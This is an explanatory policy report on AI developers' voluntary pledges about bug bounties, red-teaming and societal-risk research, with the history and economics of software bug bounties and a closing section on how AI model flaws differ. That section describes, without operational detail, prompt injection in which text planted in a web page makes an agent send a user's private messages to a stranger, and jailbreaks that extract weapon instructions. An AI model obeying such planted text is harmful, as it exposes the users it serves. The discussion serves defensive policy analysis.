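# AI companies' pledges on bug bounties, red-teaming and societal-risk research: what they can and cannot guarantee

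## What did AI companies promise?

Software companies have long relied on outsiders to find flaws in their products. A company may pay people who report security holes, invite specialists to attack its systems, or publish an address for reports. In 2023 and 2024, the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) promised governments that they would use such methods on their own systems and prioritize research on the harm AI may do to society. They made these promises in two sets of voluntary commitments. The White House under President Joe Biden secured the first, beginning in July 2023, and the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the second at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set is law, and neither penalizes a company that breaks its promises.

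### The practices behind the promises

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws covered by published rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its Transparency Hub (July 2026) that it runs bounties through HackerOne, a firm that hosts such programmes. They cover ordinary security holes and weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that scan a model's inputs and outputs for harmful material.

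A *vulnerability disclosure programme* provides a channel and rules for reporting flaws but does not pay for the reports. An example is Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy, which has a web form for security holes. The company keeps a separate e-mail address for users to report jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and other safety problems.

In *red-teaming*, a company's staff or invited outsiders try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. Anthropic's red teams, for example, look at whether someone could misuse a model for fraud.

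A *safe harbour* is a promise that protects people who look for flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules, and under a technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, citing earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, that without a safe harbour, a researcher who wants to attack a chatbot's defences uninvited in order to report weaknesses may fear legal reprisal.

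An *independent audit* is a systematic check against stated criteria by a body the company does not control, ending in a formal opinion. Anthropic's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, comes close to one, but it covers the company's management system and does not assess any particular Claude model.

| Practice | Who looks for flaws | Who sets the rules | Who learns the result |
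|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the terms | The company | The company; others only as its rules allow |
| Disclosure programme | Any outsider | The company | The company first; the public if the finder later publishes |
| Red-teaming | Staff or invited outsiders | The company, at times together with the testers | The company; the public sees what the company reports |
| Safe harbour | Outsiders working on their own initiative | The company, which defines good faith | Depends on the disclosure rules that come with the promise |
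| Independent audit | A body outside the company's control | Usually a standards body or a regulator | The company and whoever receives the formal opinion |

In every row but the last, the company being examined writes the rules. The wording of the public promises matters because a promise to a government is one of the few ways someone else could have set a minimum.

### The White House commitments

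On 21 July 2023, President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce a set of voluntary commitments. The day's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), held in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, described them as immediate undertakings. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks, and guard their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). They also agreed to encourage outsiders to report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments concern research on societal risks and the use of AI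 on problems such as cancer and climate change.

In the fourth commitment, the bounty pledge, companies acknowledge that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming". They promise either to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to encourage the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or to "include AI systems in ...". *Responsible disclosure* is an older name for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a weakness to the maker first and publishes it only after an agreed time for repair.

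The phrase "unsafe behaviors" is broad enough to include a chatbot giving a user dangerous instructions, even if nobody has broken into anything. A traditional security bounty would not cover such a report. But the phrase applies only to the first alternative. A company that already has a bounty can choose the second and add its AI products to the list of eligible systems without changing its rules on which flaws count. If those rules accept only break-ins, a report of unsafe advice may still earn nothing. A company without a bounty could seemingly meet the pledge with a single competition, because the wording allows "contests, or prizes".

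The pledge sets no payment amount, no list of flaws that a company must accept and no deadline for a reply, and it gives researchers no safe harbour. The July fact sheet and the White House announcement of a second group of signatories that September both described a reporting mechanism through which problems could be "found and fixed quickly". But the process in the commitment itself ends once the company has received the report, so a company could pay the finder and still keep its pledge without fixing the flaw or telling anyone about it.

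Some vagueness in the pledges was defensible. Voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and in 2023 there was little experience of paying for reports of bad model behaviour. But Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment at least specify its goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. The bounty pledge gives a rough goal but doesn't specify that evidence.

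The seventh commitment, the research pledge, is looser still. Its heading reads "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" and gives bias, discrimination and privacy as examples. A societal risk is harm that appears across many people or institutions rather than in one output, such as when a hiring tool marks down one group of applicants across thousands of employers. Under the heading, companies "recognize the importance" of avoiding bias and discrimination, which commits them to no particular act. They also "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse of a product), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and working to manage AI's risks.

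The heading refers to research on societal risks, but neither sentence mentions it. The only research they mention is "AI safety research", which a company could read as work on jailbreaks or weapons. The text doesn't specify a budget, a headcount or which other activities companies should "prioritize" the research over, so a company with two people studying discrimination could claim to have met the pledge as easily as one with two hundred. The pledge also omits job loss, an obvious societal risk. The closest it comes is the eighth commitment, which includes a promise to support training for students and workers.

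Wang and colleagues had this problem when they tried to score the signatories on public evidence. They split the research pledge into four yes-or-no questions, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children, and found all four "exceptionally broad and difficult to judge". Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it, because the text gave them no way to weigh one against the other. The exercise led them to question whether such general commitments mean anything.

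The first commitment, on red-teaming, is more detailed. Companies promise internal and external testing for all major public releases of new models within scope, with help from "independent domain experts". They promise to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of connecting a model to tools and physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. They also promise to disclose their red-teaming procedures and, under the sixth commitment, to report on the results of adversarial testing.

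The companies still choose the experts and decide how much time and access to give them. The fact sheet described testing *before* release, but the commitment ties testing to releases without specifying when it must happen. It also doesn't oblige a company to hold a model back, however bad the results. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), described some of the commitments as calling for third-party oversight, but the text of the commitments names no overseer and doesn't contain the word "audit".

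### Which models, and which companies

A short clause at the top of the July text narrows most of these pledges. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Read strictly, this excludes every model on the market on the day of signing. The bounty pledge covers only "systems within scope", so it would apply to stronger future systems but not to the chatbots that millions of people were using that summer. The research pledge refers to AI systems in general, so the limit does not seem to apply to it.

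In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has a different scope clause, which compares new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The change made sense for firms whose models were weaker than GPT-4, because it covered their next flagship model. Under the July clause, they could have kept releasing models without any of them being covered.

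In both versions, the model-specific pledges do not cover a smaller, cheaper and less powerful model that a company releases after its flagship, even if it is meant for a much larger public. Neither version sets a test for "overall more powerful", such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing power. The September text does not specify whether its clause also replaced the one that the first seven companies had accepted.

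Some other edits softened the red-teaming commitment. Testing now had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations", and companies were to consider the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The wording of the bounty and research pledges did not change. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

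### How long the promises last

The same sentence in both White House texts states that companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. It does not specify who decides when that has happened, or whether a state or foreign law would count.

Federal policy has since changed without settling the matter. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on the commitments, and Trump later rescinded it. Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the commitments themselves. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Fortune (2026) reported that participation is voluntary for developers. It is hard to describe a voluntary national security scheme as regulation on the same issues as bug bounties for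 outsiders or research on discrimination.

State law comes closer to covering the same issues as the pledges. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 and other rules. The framework covers cyber attacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the red-teaming commitment. It does not list bias and discrimination, so on a plain reading the research pledge is still in effect.

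It is less clear whether the companies agree. After the November 2024 election, reporters for FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce answered in general terms. The public record of the commitments is also informal. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had found that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its site. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, responded that it still intended to honour them, and in August 2025 Anthropic listed them among its voluntary commitments.

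### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the American commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the other seven as Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai, xAI, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. In total, 26 organisations have signed at least one of the two sets, and ten have signed both. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed only the American commitments.

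The main promise in Seoul was new: each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. A single sentence before that contains the older pledges. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the signatories affirm that they will implement "current best practices" and then list eight, matching the eight White House commitments in the same order. They include "to incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" and "to prioritize research on societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems".

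Both pledges are less detailed than they were in the American text. The later version no longer mentions bounties, contests or prizes, so a company could argue that a disclosure form and a public thank-you are incentive enough. The research pledge no longer mentions bias, discrimination or privacy, and red-teaming now concerns "severe and novel threats", whereas the American text included societal risks. The scope is wider in one respect, because "frontier AI" covers general-purpose models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them.

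The duty to report back is also uneven. The Seoul text has eight numbered paragraphs on safety frameworks, and companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six. The bounty and research pledges are in a sentence outside the numbered paragraphs, so that promise does not cover them. The eighth paragraph comes closest to the bounty pledge. In it, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

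## How do bug bounties work in software, and what have they achieved?

The bug bounties in both sets of commitments come from software security, where companies have used them since the 1990s. Economists and computer scientists have studied what these programmes cost and how many flaws they find. Bounties have also gone wrong in ways relevant to anyone copying them.

### One report from start to finish

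The bounty for curl, a free program for moving data across networks, gives an unusually clear view of the process. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations. The project ran the bounty from April 2019 to January 2026, and Stenberg published figures on it in a series of posts ending with *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

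Someone reporting a flaw starts with the programme's *scope*, the published list of systems and kinds of flaw it accepts. curl's bounty covered the software but not the project's website or servers. It paid nothing for the many reports it received of "information exposure" on the website, whose entire content is already in a public archive.

The researcher then looks for a flaw in something on the list. A few of curl's valid reports came from users who happened to notice something odd, but most came from people who had worked hard to find a flaw. Some wrote their own *fuzzers*, programs that feed software large numbers of strange inputs until something breaks, and ran them on code that the project's own fuzzers had not reached. Others checked earlier fixes for gaps.

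The person reporting the flaw then provides a *proof of concept*, usually code or steps that the maintainers can run to confirm that the flaw is real. Programmes differ in how strictly they require one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to consider reports that gave just enough information to alert it to a flaw, but its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) now requires a simple, reproducible test case for a reward.

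The maintainers then *triage* the reports, sorting them by validity, novelty and severity. Most reports fail at this stage. By late 2024 curl had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, about 15%, as security flaws. Another 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described no bug. The typical report got a first reply within an hour and a verdict within 36 hours, which is fast for a team of seven people, most of whom work on curl part-time. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) note in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that most reports to Google's programme also lead to no repair work.

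Sridhar and Ng (2021) explain in *Hacking for good* that only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so a valid report may still earn nothing. They add that slow repairs make duplicate reports more likely, because the flaw stays in the product for others to find. In their data from HackerOne, the median time to resolve a report was 52 days.

The reward for a flaw depends on its severity grade. In both the curl and Mozilla programmes, whoever runs the bounty sets that grade. curl paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Researchers usually rated their flaws several degrees more severe than the curl team did, and the team sometimes set the grade against the researcher's will. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $20,000 but normally pays only for the top two grades. Researchers may take part in the discussion, but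 a Mozilla committee makes the final decision.

Finally, the maintainers repair the flaw, release a new version and publish a notice. A confirmed flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known security flaws. Users of a program like curl need the notice because they stay exposed until they install the new version. A company that runs software on its own servers can repair it without its users doing anything, so it has less practical reason to tell them.

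### Where the rules came from

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers who told a software maker about a flaw often heard nothing back, and the flaw stayed in the product. In 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet, the US Defense Department funded a coordination centre, now known as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre took reports of flaws, passed them privately to the makers and published warnings. Critics complained that makers could take as long as they liked to fix a flaw while their users remained exposed without knowing it.

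Supporters of *full disclosure* published the details immediately, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. They argued that users had a right to protect themselves and that only public embarrassment made companies act. The companies replied that attackers read the list too. Immediate publication did help attackers, but companies had little reason to hurry without the threat of publication.

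This quarrel led to coordinated disclosure with a fixed deadline. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after a report, whether or not the maker had a fix ready. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, began in 2014 with a 90-day limit, which became the usual reference point. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the makers, allows 120 days. The researchers who found Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the design of computer processors, waited seven months to publish because the flaws were so hard to fix.

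The deadline puts pressure on the maker because a researcher who hasn't agreed to stay silent can always publish without the maker's consent. A bounty can remove that pressure if the researcher must agree to confidentiality to be paid.

The practice of paying people who report flaws developed alongside these norms. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) names Netscape as the forerunner, with a 1995 bounty for a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010, and Microsoft started its first bounties in 2013. In 2016 the Defense Department announced Hack the Pentagon, the first bounty run by the US federal government.

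Government then pushed a cheaper alternative, disclosure programmes that don't pay for reports. Sridhar and Ng write that the Department of Homeland Security told all government agencies to create one in late 2019. Large companies were slower to adopt them. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne count in which 93% of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, had no disclosure policy.

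### What bounties find, and at what price

The early evidence was encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of the Chrome and Firefox bounties. Chrome paid 501 bounties totalling about $580,000 (about $1,160 each), and Firefox paid 190 totalling about $570,000 (about $3,000 each). Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security notices and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost less than $200,000 a year, and the researchers judged that both compared well with hiring full-time security staff.

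The people who found the flaws did less well. Most of those rewarded had received only one reward, and the work usually paid less than a full-time job. At curl, the 69 rewards paid by late 2024 went to 27 people, and one researcher, Harry Sintonen, earned 25 of them.

Such cost comparisons are incomplete. Sridhar and Ng describe a later analysis of public programmes that put the average annual cost at $85,000, less than the cost of two software engineers in the UK. But that figure excluded the platform's fees, the cost of managing the programme and the staff time spent sifting reports. Opening a programme to everyone greatly increases the amount of sifting. Public programmes engage 3.5 times as many hackers as private, invitation-only ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports.

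### The hunter's sum

To see where bounty hunters put their effort, it helps to work out what a hunt is worth to one of them. Suppose a flaw pays $10,000. A researcher thinks she has a 10% chance of finding it and that, if she does, there is an even chance that somebody else has already reported it. Her chance of being paid is 5%, so the hunt is worth $500 to her on average, before costs:

*expected payment = chance of finding the flaw × chance of being first × reward*

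If the hunt would take 40 hours, she can expect $12.50 an hour. Another flaw might pay only $1,000, but if she has a 60% chance of reporting it first and the search would take five hours, she can expect $600, or $120 an hour. She therefore goes after the flaw with the smaller bounty.

This calculation leaves out the harm each flaw could do. She would still choose the second flaw even if the first could expose the records of a million people and the second those of a dozen. Harm affects her decision only through the reward, which is why programmes pay more for severe flaws. But if her chance of being paid for the $10,000 flaw falls from 5% to 1%, the company must raise the reward to $50,000 to keep the hunt worth $500 to her on average.

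In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and concluded that the chance of finding another flaw in a given programme drops so fast that higher rewards can hardly make up for it. They also found that the number of flaws found grows faster than the number of hunters, so a company wants as many hunters as possible, but each hunter then faces more competition. The hunter's best move is often to leave for a newly launched programme, where the easy flaws are still there. On this account, an old and heavily searched product gets less attention, even if its remaining flaws are the worst ones.

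Sridhar and Ng tested several of these ideas on a larger dataset. Ng worked at HackerOne, which gave them access to private as well as public programmes, with more than 50,000 valid reports between August 2014 and January 2020. They confirmed that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age. The typical programme received four a month, and a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer a month than one at the 25th percentile. They suggest that a company can slow the decline by adding new products to the scope.

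Unlike Maillart and colleagues, Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect of new programmes on existing ones. A simple correlation between launches and reports can mislead, because companies may join a platform when it is receiving many reports. Sridhar and Ng therefore used the number of data breaches made public in the previous nine months, which they reasoned would push companies to launch bounties without directly changing the number of reports elsewhere.

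Their simple regression did show a small, significant loss of 0.038 reports a month for every new programme. The more careful method gave a larger loss of 0.067, but with a standard error of 0.08, so the data are consistent with no effect or with a loss several times the first estimate. The study therefore does not confirm that new programmes draw hunters away, but it does not show that Maillart and colleagues were wrong either.

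### Does higher pay bring better reports?

Sridhar and Ng also estimated the *price elasticity* of bug hunting, the percentage change in reports for each 1% change in pay. They put it between 0.1 and 0.2, so a company that raised its bounties by 10% could expect only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They saw this as good news for small companies, because it suggested that many hunters care about reputation, experience or doing good as much as money. But they had no data on how severe the bugs were, which they acknowledge probably made their estimate too low. Programme managers at HackerOne told them that the best hackers respond to price but beginners barely do.

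The study of Google supports the managers. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main programme, increasing the top-tier maximum from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of them Google researchers, compared the flaws reported from January 2023 until the increase with those reported in the six months after it. Their data covered 957 flaws reported by 487 people, and they used two other Google programmes with unchanged rewards for comparison.

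Total reports of flaws rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but the researchers could not establish that the higher pay had caused the overall rise. The picture was clearer for the valuable flaws:

| Kind of flaw | Extra flaws a month after the rise | Price elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| In Google's most sensitive systems | 3.0 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Graded high or critical in severity | 5.5 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
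| In reports of exceptional quality | 3.2 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The interval for the elasticity in the most sensitive systems is very wide because few flaws in them are reported each month, but even its lower end is far above Sridhar and Ng's estimate for reports in general. Programmes with unchanged rewards saw no comparable rise. The elasticity for all severe flaws together, however, is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate. The most likely explanation is that researchers moved their effort to the systems where Google had raised rewards the most.

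With the higher pay, veterans turned to more valuable targets and a few very productive researchers joined, but the number of newcomers did not rise. Wang, Banchio and colleagues think that most participants report flaws they come across and care little about the amount, while a minority treat the work as an important source of income. A company that wants this minority to search its most dangerous systems has to pay them for it.

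But criminals and governments can outbid the company. Brokers who resell flaws for use in attacks have offered more than $1 million for some of them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, has suggested that this affects which companies hear about their flaws, because a flaw in a bank's systems is easier to profit from than one in a social network. Sridhar and Ng did find that financial firms received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than firms in other industries. However, the estimate was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and banks may have better defences.

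### Counting flaws does not measure security

Nearly all of these studies count reports. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) points out that a count cannot show how much safer a product has become, because it ignores how likely anyone else was to discover each flaw. A repair may have prevented a disaster if attackers were about to find the flaw, but the company has paid for no added protection if nobody else would ever have found it.

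*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* examined the benefit of bounties by comparing the flaws that outsiders, the makers' own staff and attackers found in Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox. Outsiders found significantly different kinds of flaws from the staff, which is a good argument for having a bounty. But they also found different kinds from the ones attackers used, and the study recommends that programmes reward bug hunters more for looking where attackers look.

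Flaws often come from bad habits in how a company writes software. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bounty programme, argues that only large companies have the resources to trace a flaw back to the habit that caused it. If so, large companies should in time receive fewer reports. Sridhar and Ng found that companies with higher revenue received very slightly more, and took this as evidence against her argument. The evidence is weak, because large companies also have more software to search and the number of reports doesn't show what a company learned from earlier ones.

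The software evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that bounties find real flaws a company's own staff would miss, often cheaply. No study here measures how many break-ins bounties have prevented, or how many serious flaws remain after the hunters have moved on.

### Uber's $100,000 payment

In 2016 intruders copied the personal information of 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. It did not tell the people affected. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach.

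The public learned of the breach in November 2017, after Uber replaced its chief executive. In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, the security chief who had arranged the payment, of obstructing the Commission's investigation and concealing a felony.

The payment had little in common with a bounty except that it went through the same channel. A bounty hunter shows that a break-in is possible and stops there, whereas these intruders took the data and then demanded money. But an outsider looking at Uber's payments could not have seen the difference. Uber controlled the scope, the amount, the confidentiality terms and the decision to call the incident a bounty, and needed no one else's approval. Uber later worked with HackerOne to define good-faith research more clearly in its rules. Clearer rules help honest researchers but would not have stopped a company willing to misrepresent what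 had happened.

### The flood of machine-written reports

The second failure came from the people submitting reports. In the second half of 2024, curl began to receive long, confidently worded reports of flaws that did not exist, written by people who had asked a chatbot to find some. Stenberg called these reports "AI slop". By mid-2025 they made up about 20% of submissions, and only about 5% of all reports that year had turned out to be genuine, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

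Most bad reports used to be obviously bad, and the team could reject them in a few minutes. A polished one takes much longer to disprove. Three or four members of the security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, and in one week in 2025 they received eight pieces of slop. At that rate, the eight reports took at least 12 hours of work, on a team where some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

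People kept sending these reports because even a small chance of a reward can justify the little effort they take. A 1% chance at a $500 reward is worth only $5, which is too little for an afternoon's work but can easily justify two minutes with a chatbot. The sender loses almost nothing if the report is false, but the maintainers have to spend time checking it.

curl tried several remedies. LWN, a news site for Linux and open-source software, reported from Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM conference in 2026 that the project had added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI. That worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Stenberg also rejected a submission fee, because handling payments from around the world would be a burden and a fee would put off some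 people with real flaws to report.

On 31 January 2026 curl ended its bounty, after 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. But according to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful rise in reports over the same year. Payment alone therefore cannot explain what happened to curl, and Stenberg said he did not know why his project had suffered more than others.

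### More real flaws than people can repair

In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had gone back to receiving reports through HackerOne in March, having found GitHub's reporting tool inadequate, and that junk reports were no longer a problem. He told the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, in *New problem*, that the main cause was better AI tools and that countless other projects had seen the same change. He did not credit the end of the bounty. Almost all of the good reports now came from people using AI.

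In a post quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026), Stenberg wrote that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were long, detailed and better than ever. He wrote that he was working more than he ever had and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

Many of the flaws are real. The June release of curl fixed 18 of them, which Stenberg (2026) called a record for a single release. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reported that AISLE, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, had found six. One of the 18 had been in the code for 25 years, despite almost seven years of bounties and the attention of some very skilled people. A long-running bounty therefore doesn't prove that a program is free of flaws.

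AI tools are less good at judging what they have found. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic, at the project's request, ran a scanner over curl's code and reported what it described as 45 security flaws. The curl team confirmed five. In a later account, Stenberg (2026) classed another 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The change recommended in the remaining report would have created the flaw it was meant to prevent. He considered the reports high in quality but thought they labelled bugs as security flaws far too often. The scanner's confirmation rate of 11% was below the average for curl's reports in 2026.

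A review led by a human expert had a similar early result. In June an engineer from Trail of Bits, a security firm, finished a week-long review of curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. When Stenberg wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (2026), the team had so far confirmed one as a security flaw.

So the scarce resource is now the time of people who can judge and repair flaws, rather than the ability to find them. Mozilla requires a reproducible test case, which shifts some of the work back to the finder, and a machine can run the test before a person reads the report. This works well against invented flaws but helps much less with real ones, because somebody must still grade the flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else and prepare the release. Wang, Banchio and colleagues list how useful AI is for triage among the questions that future research needs to answer.

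curl's own answer was to close the door for a while. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would handle no security reports at all during July and would accept them again from 3 August. Anyone who found a serious flaw in that month had to hold on to it, publish it or take it elsewhere. curl has since scheduled a new version for 14 October with repairs for 22 flaws. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the team moved the date forward by a few weeks because one of them was too serious to wait.

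## How do flaws in AI models differ from software bugs?

When someone reports a bug in curl, its maintainers can run a proof of concept, watch the program fail and correct the faulty code. Dangerous advice from a language model does not come from a faulty line of code, and the model may give it only occasionally.

### What counts as a vulnerability

MITRE, which manages the CVE catalogue, defines a vulnerability as a problem resulting from a weakness that someone can exploit, damaging a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker might read secret data, tamper with data, or stop the system from working.

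Some AI problems fit this definition well. Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as a browser or an e-mail account) to summarise a web page. Text that an attacker planted in the page makes the agent send the user's private messages to a stranger. This is a prompt injection. Like ordinary data theft, it involves an attacker, a victim and a breach of confidentiality. Google's early reward criteria for AI products, reproduced in Dark Reading's *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, covered prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account.

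Biased or dangerous advice is much less like a software bug. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two incidents in which lawyers submitted court briefs containing case law that a chatbot had invented. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, although nobody had attacked the system. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A user who gets weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot has exploited a weakness, but no account or private data is affected, and the eventual victims are people outside the conversation.

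Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, therefore proposed a wider term, *flaw*, for "any unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Flaws can include invented court cases and biased advice as well as data theft. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, widened the term to include conditions that allow breaches of an "implicit" policy on safety or security, so a problem can count as a flaw even if the developer never wrote a rule against it.

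### Flaws that appear only some of the time

A language model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the company's bounty staff sometimes can't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, and a problem can disappear and return as the company adjusts a model. When an attempt fails, the staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem occurs about once in a hundred tries and they should keep trying.

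OpenAI has dealt with this by setting a threshold. Under the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, an attack in which planted text hijacks a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works in 5% of tries fails this test. But if the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in *n* tries is

*1 − (1 − success rate)ⁿ*

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. An attacker who plants malicious text where 100 agents will read it can expect about five successes.

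The same formula shows how much work a rare flaw makes for the people checking it:

| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 299 |

A good argument for a threshold is that a team that gives up after five tries will see most attacks with a 50% success rate but miss about three-quarters of those with a 5% rate. After a repair, five failed attacks in a row are decent evidence that a 50% flaw is gone but almost no evidence that a 5% flaw is gone. A threshold also discourages people from submitting a single odd output.

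The argument against OpenAI's threshold is that attackers can keep trying, and that a success rate doesn't measure the harm a successful attack does. A 5% chance of leaking someone's medical records is worse than a 60% chance of deleting a calendar entry, but only the second could meet the threshold. The 99.4% figure assumes that the tries are independent. It would be lower if OpenAI noticed the failed attempts and blocked the planted text, or if the attacker kept targeting one user whose settings always stopped the attack.

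Automated testing weakens the case for the threshold, at least for agents. If an attack is meant to send data to a test address, a program can run it 299 times and count the deliveries without anyone reading the outputs. By contrast, a person usually has to judge whether medical or legal advice is dangerous, so repeated testing takes much more work. OpenAI applies its 50% threshold to agent hijacking, where software can do much of the checking. A lower threshold for attacks that cause severe harm seems a better compromise.

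Some failures are not worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. Developers consider some other outputs unacceptable even if they occur only once. How much a given failure matters depends on what the developer meant the model to do.

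### Deciding what the model should have done

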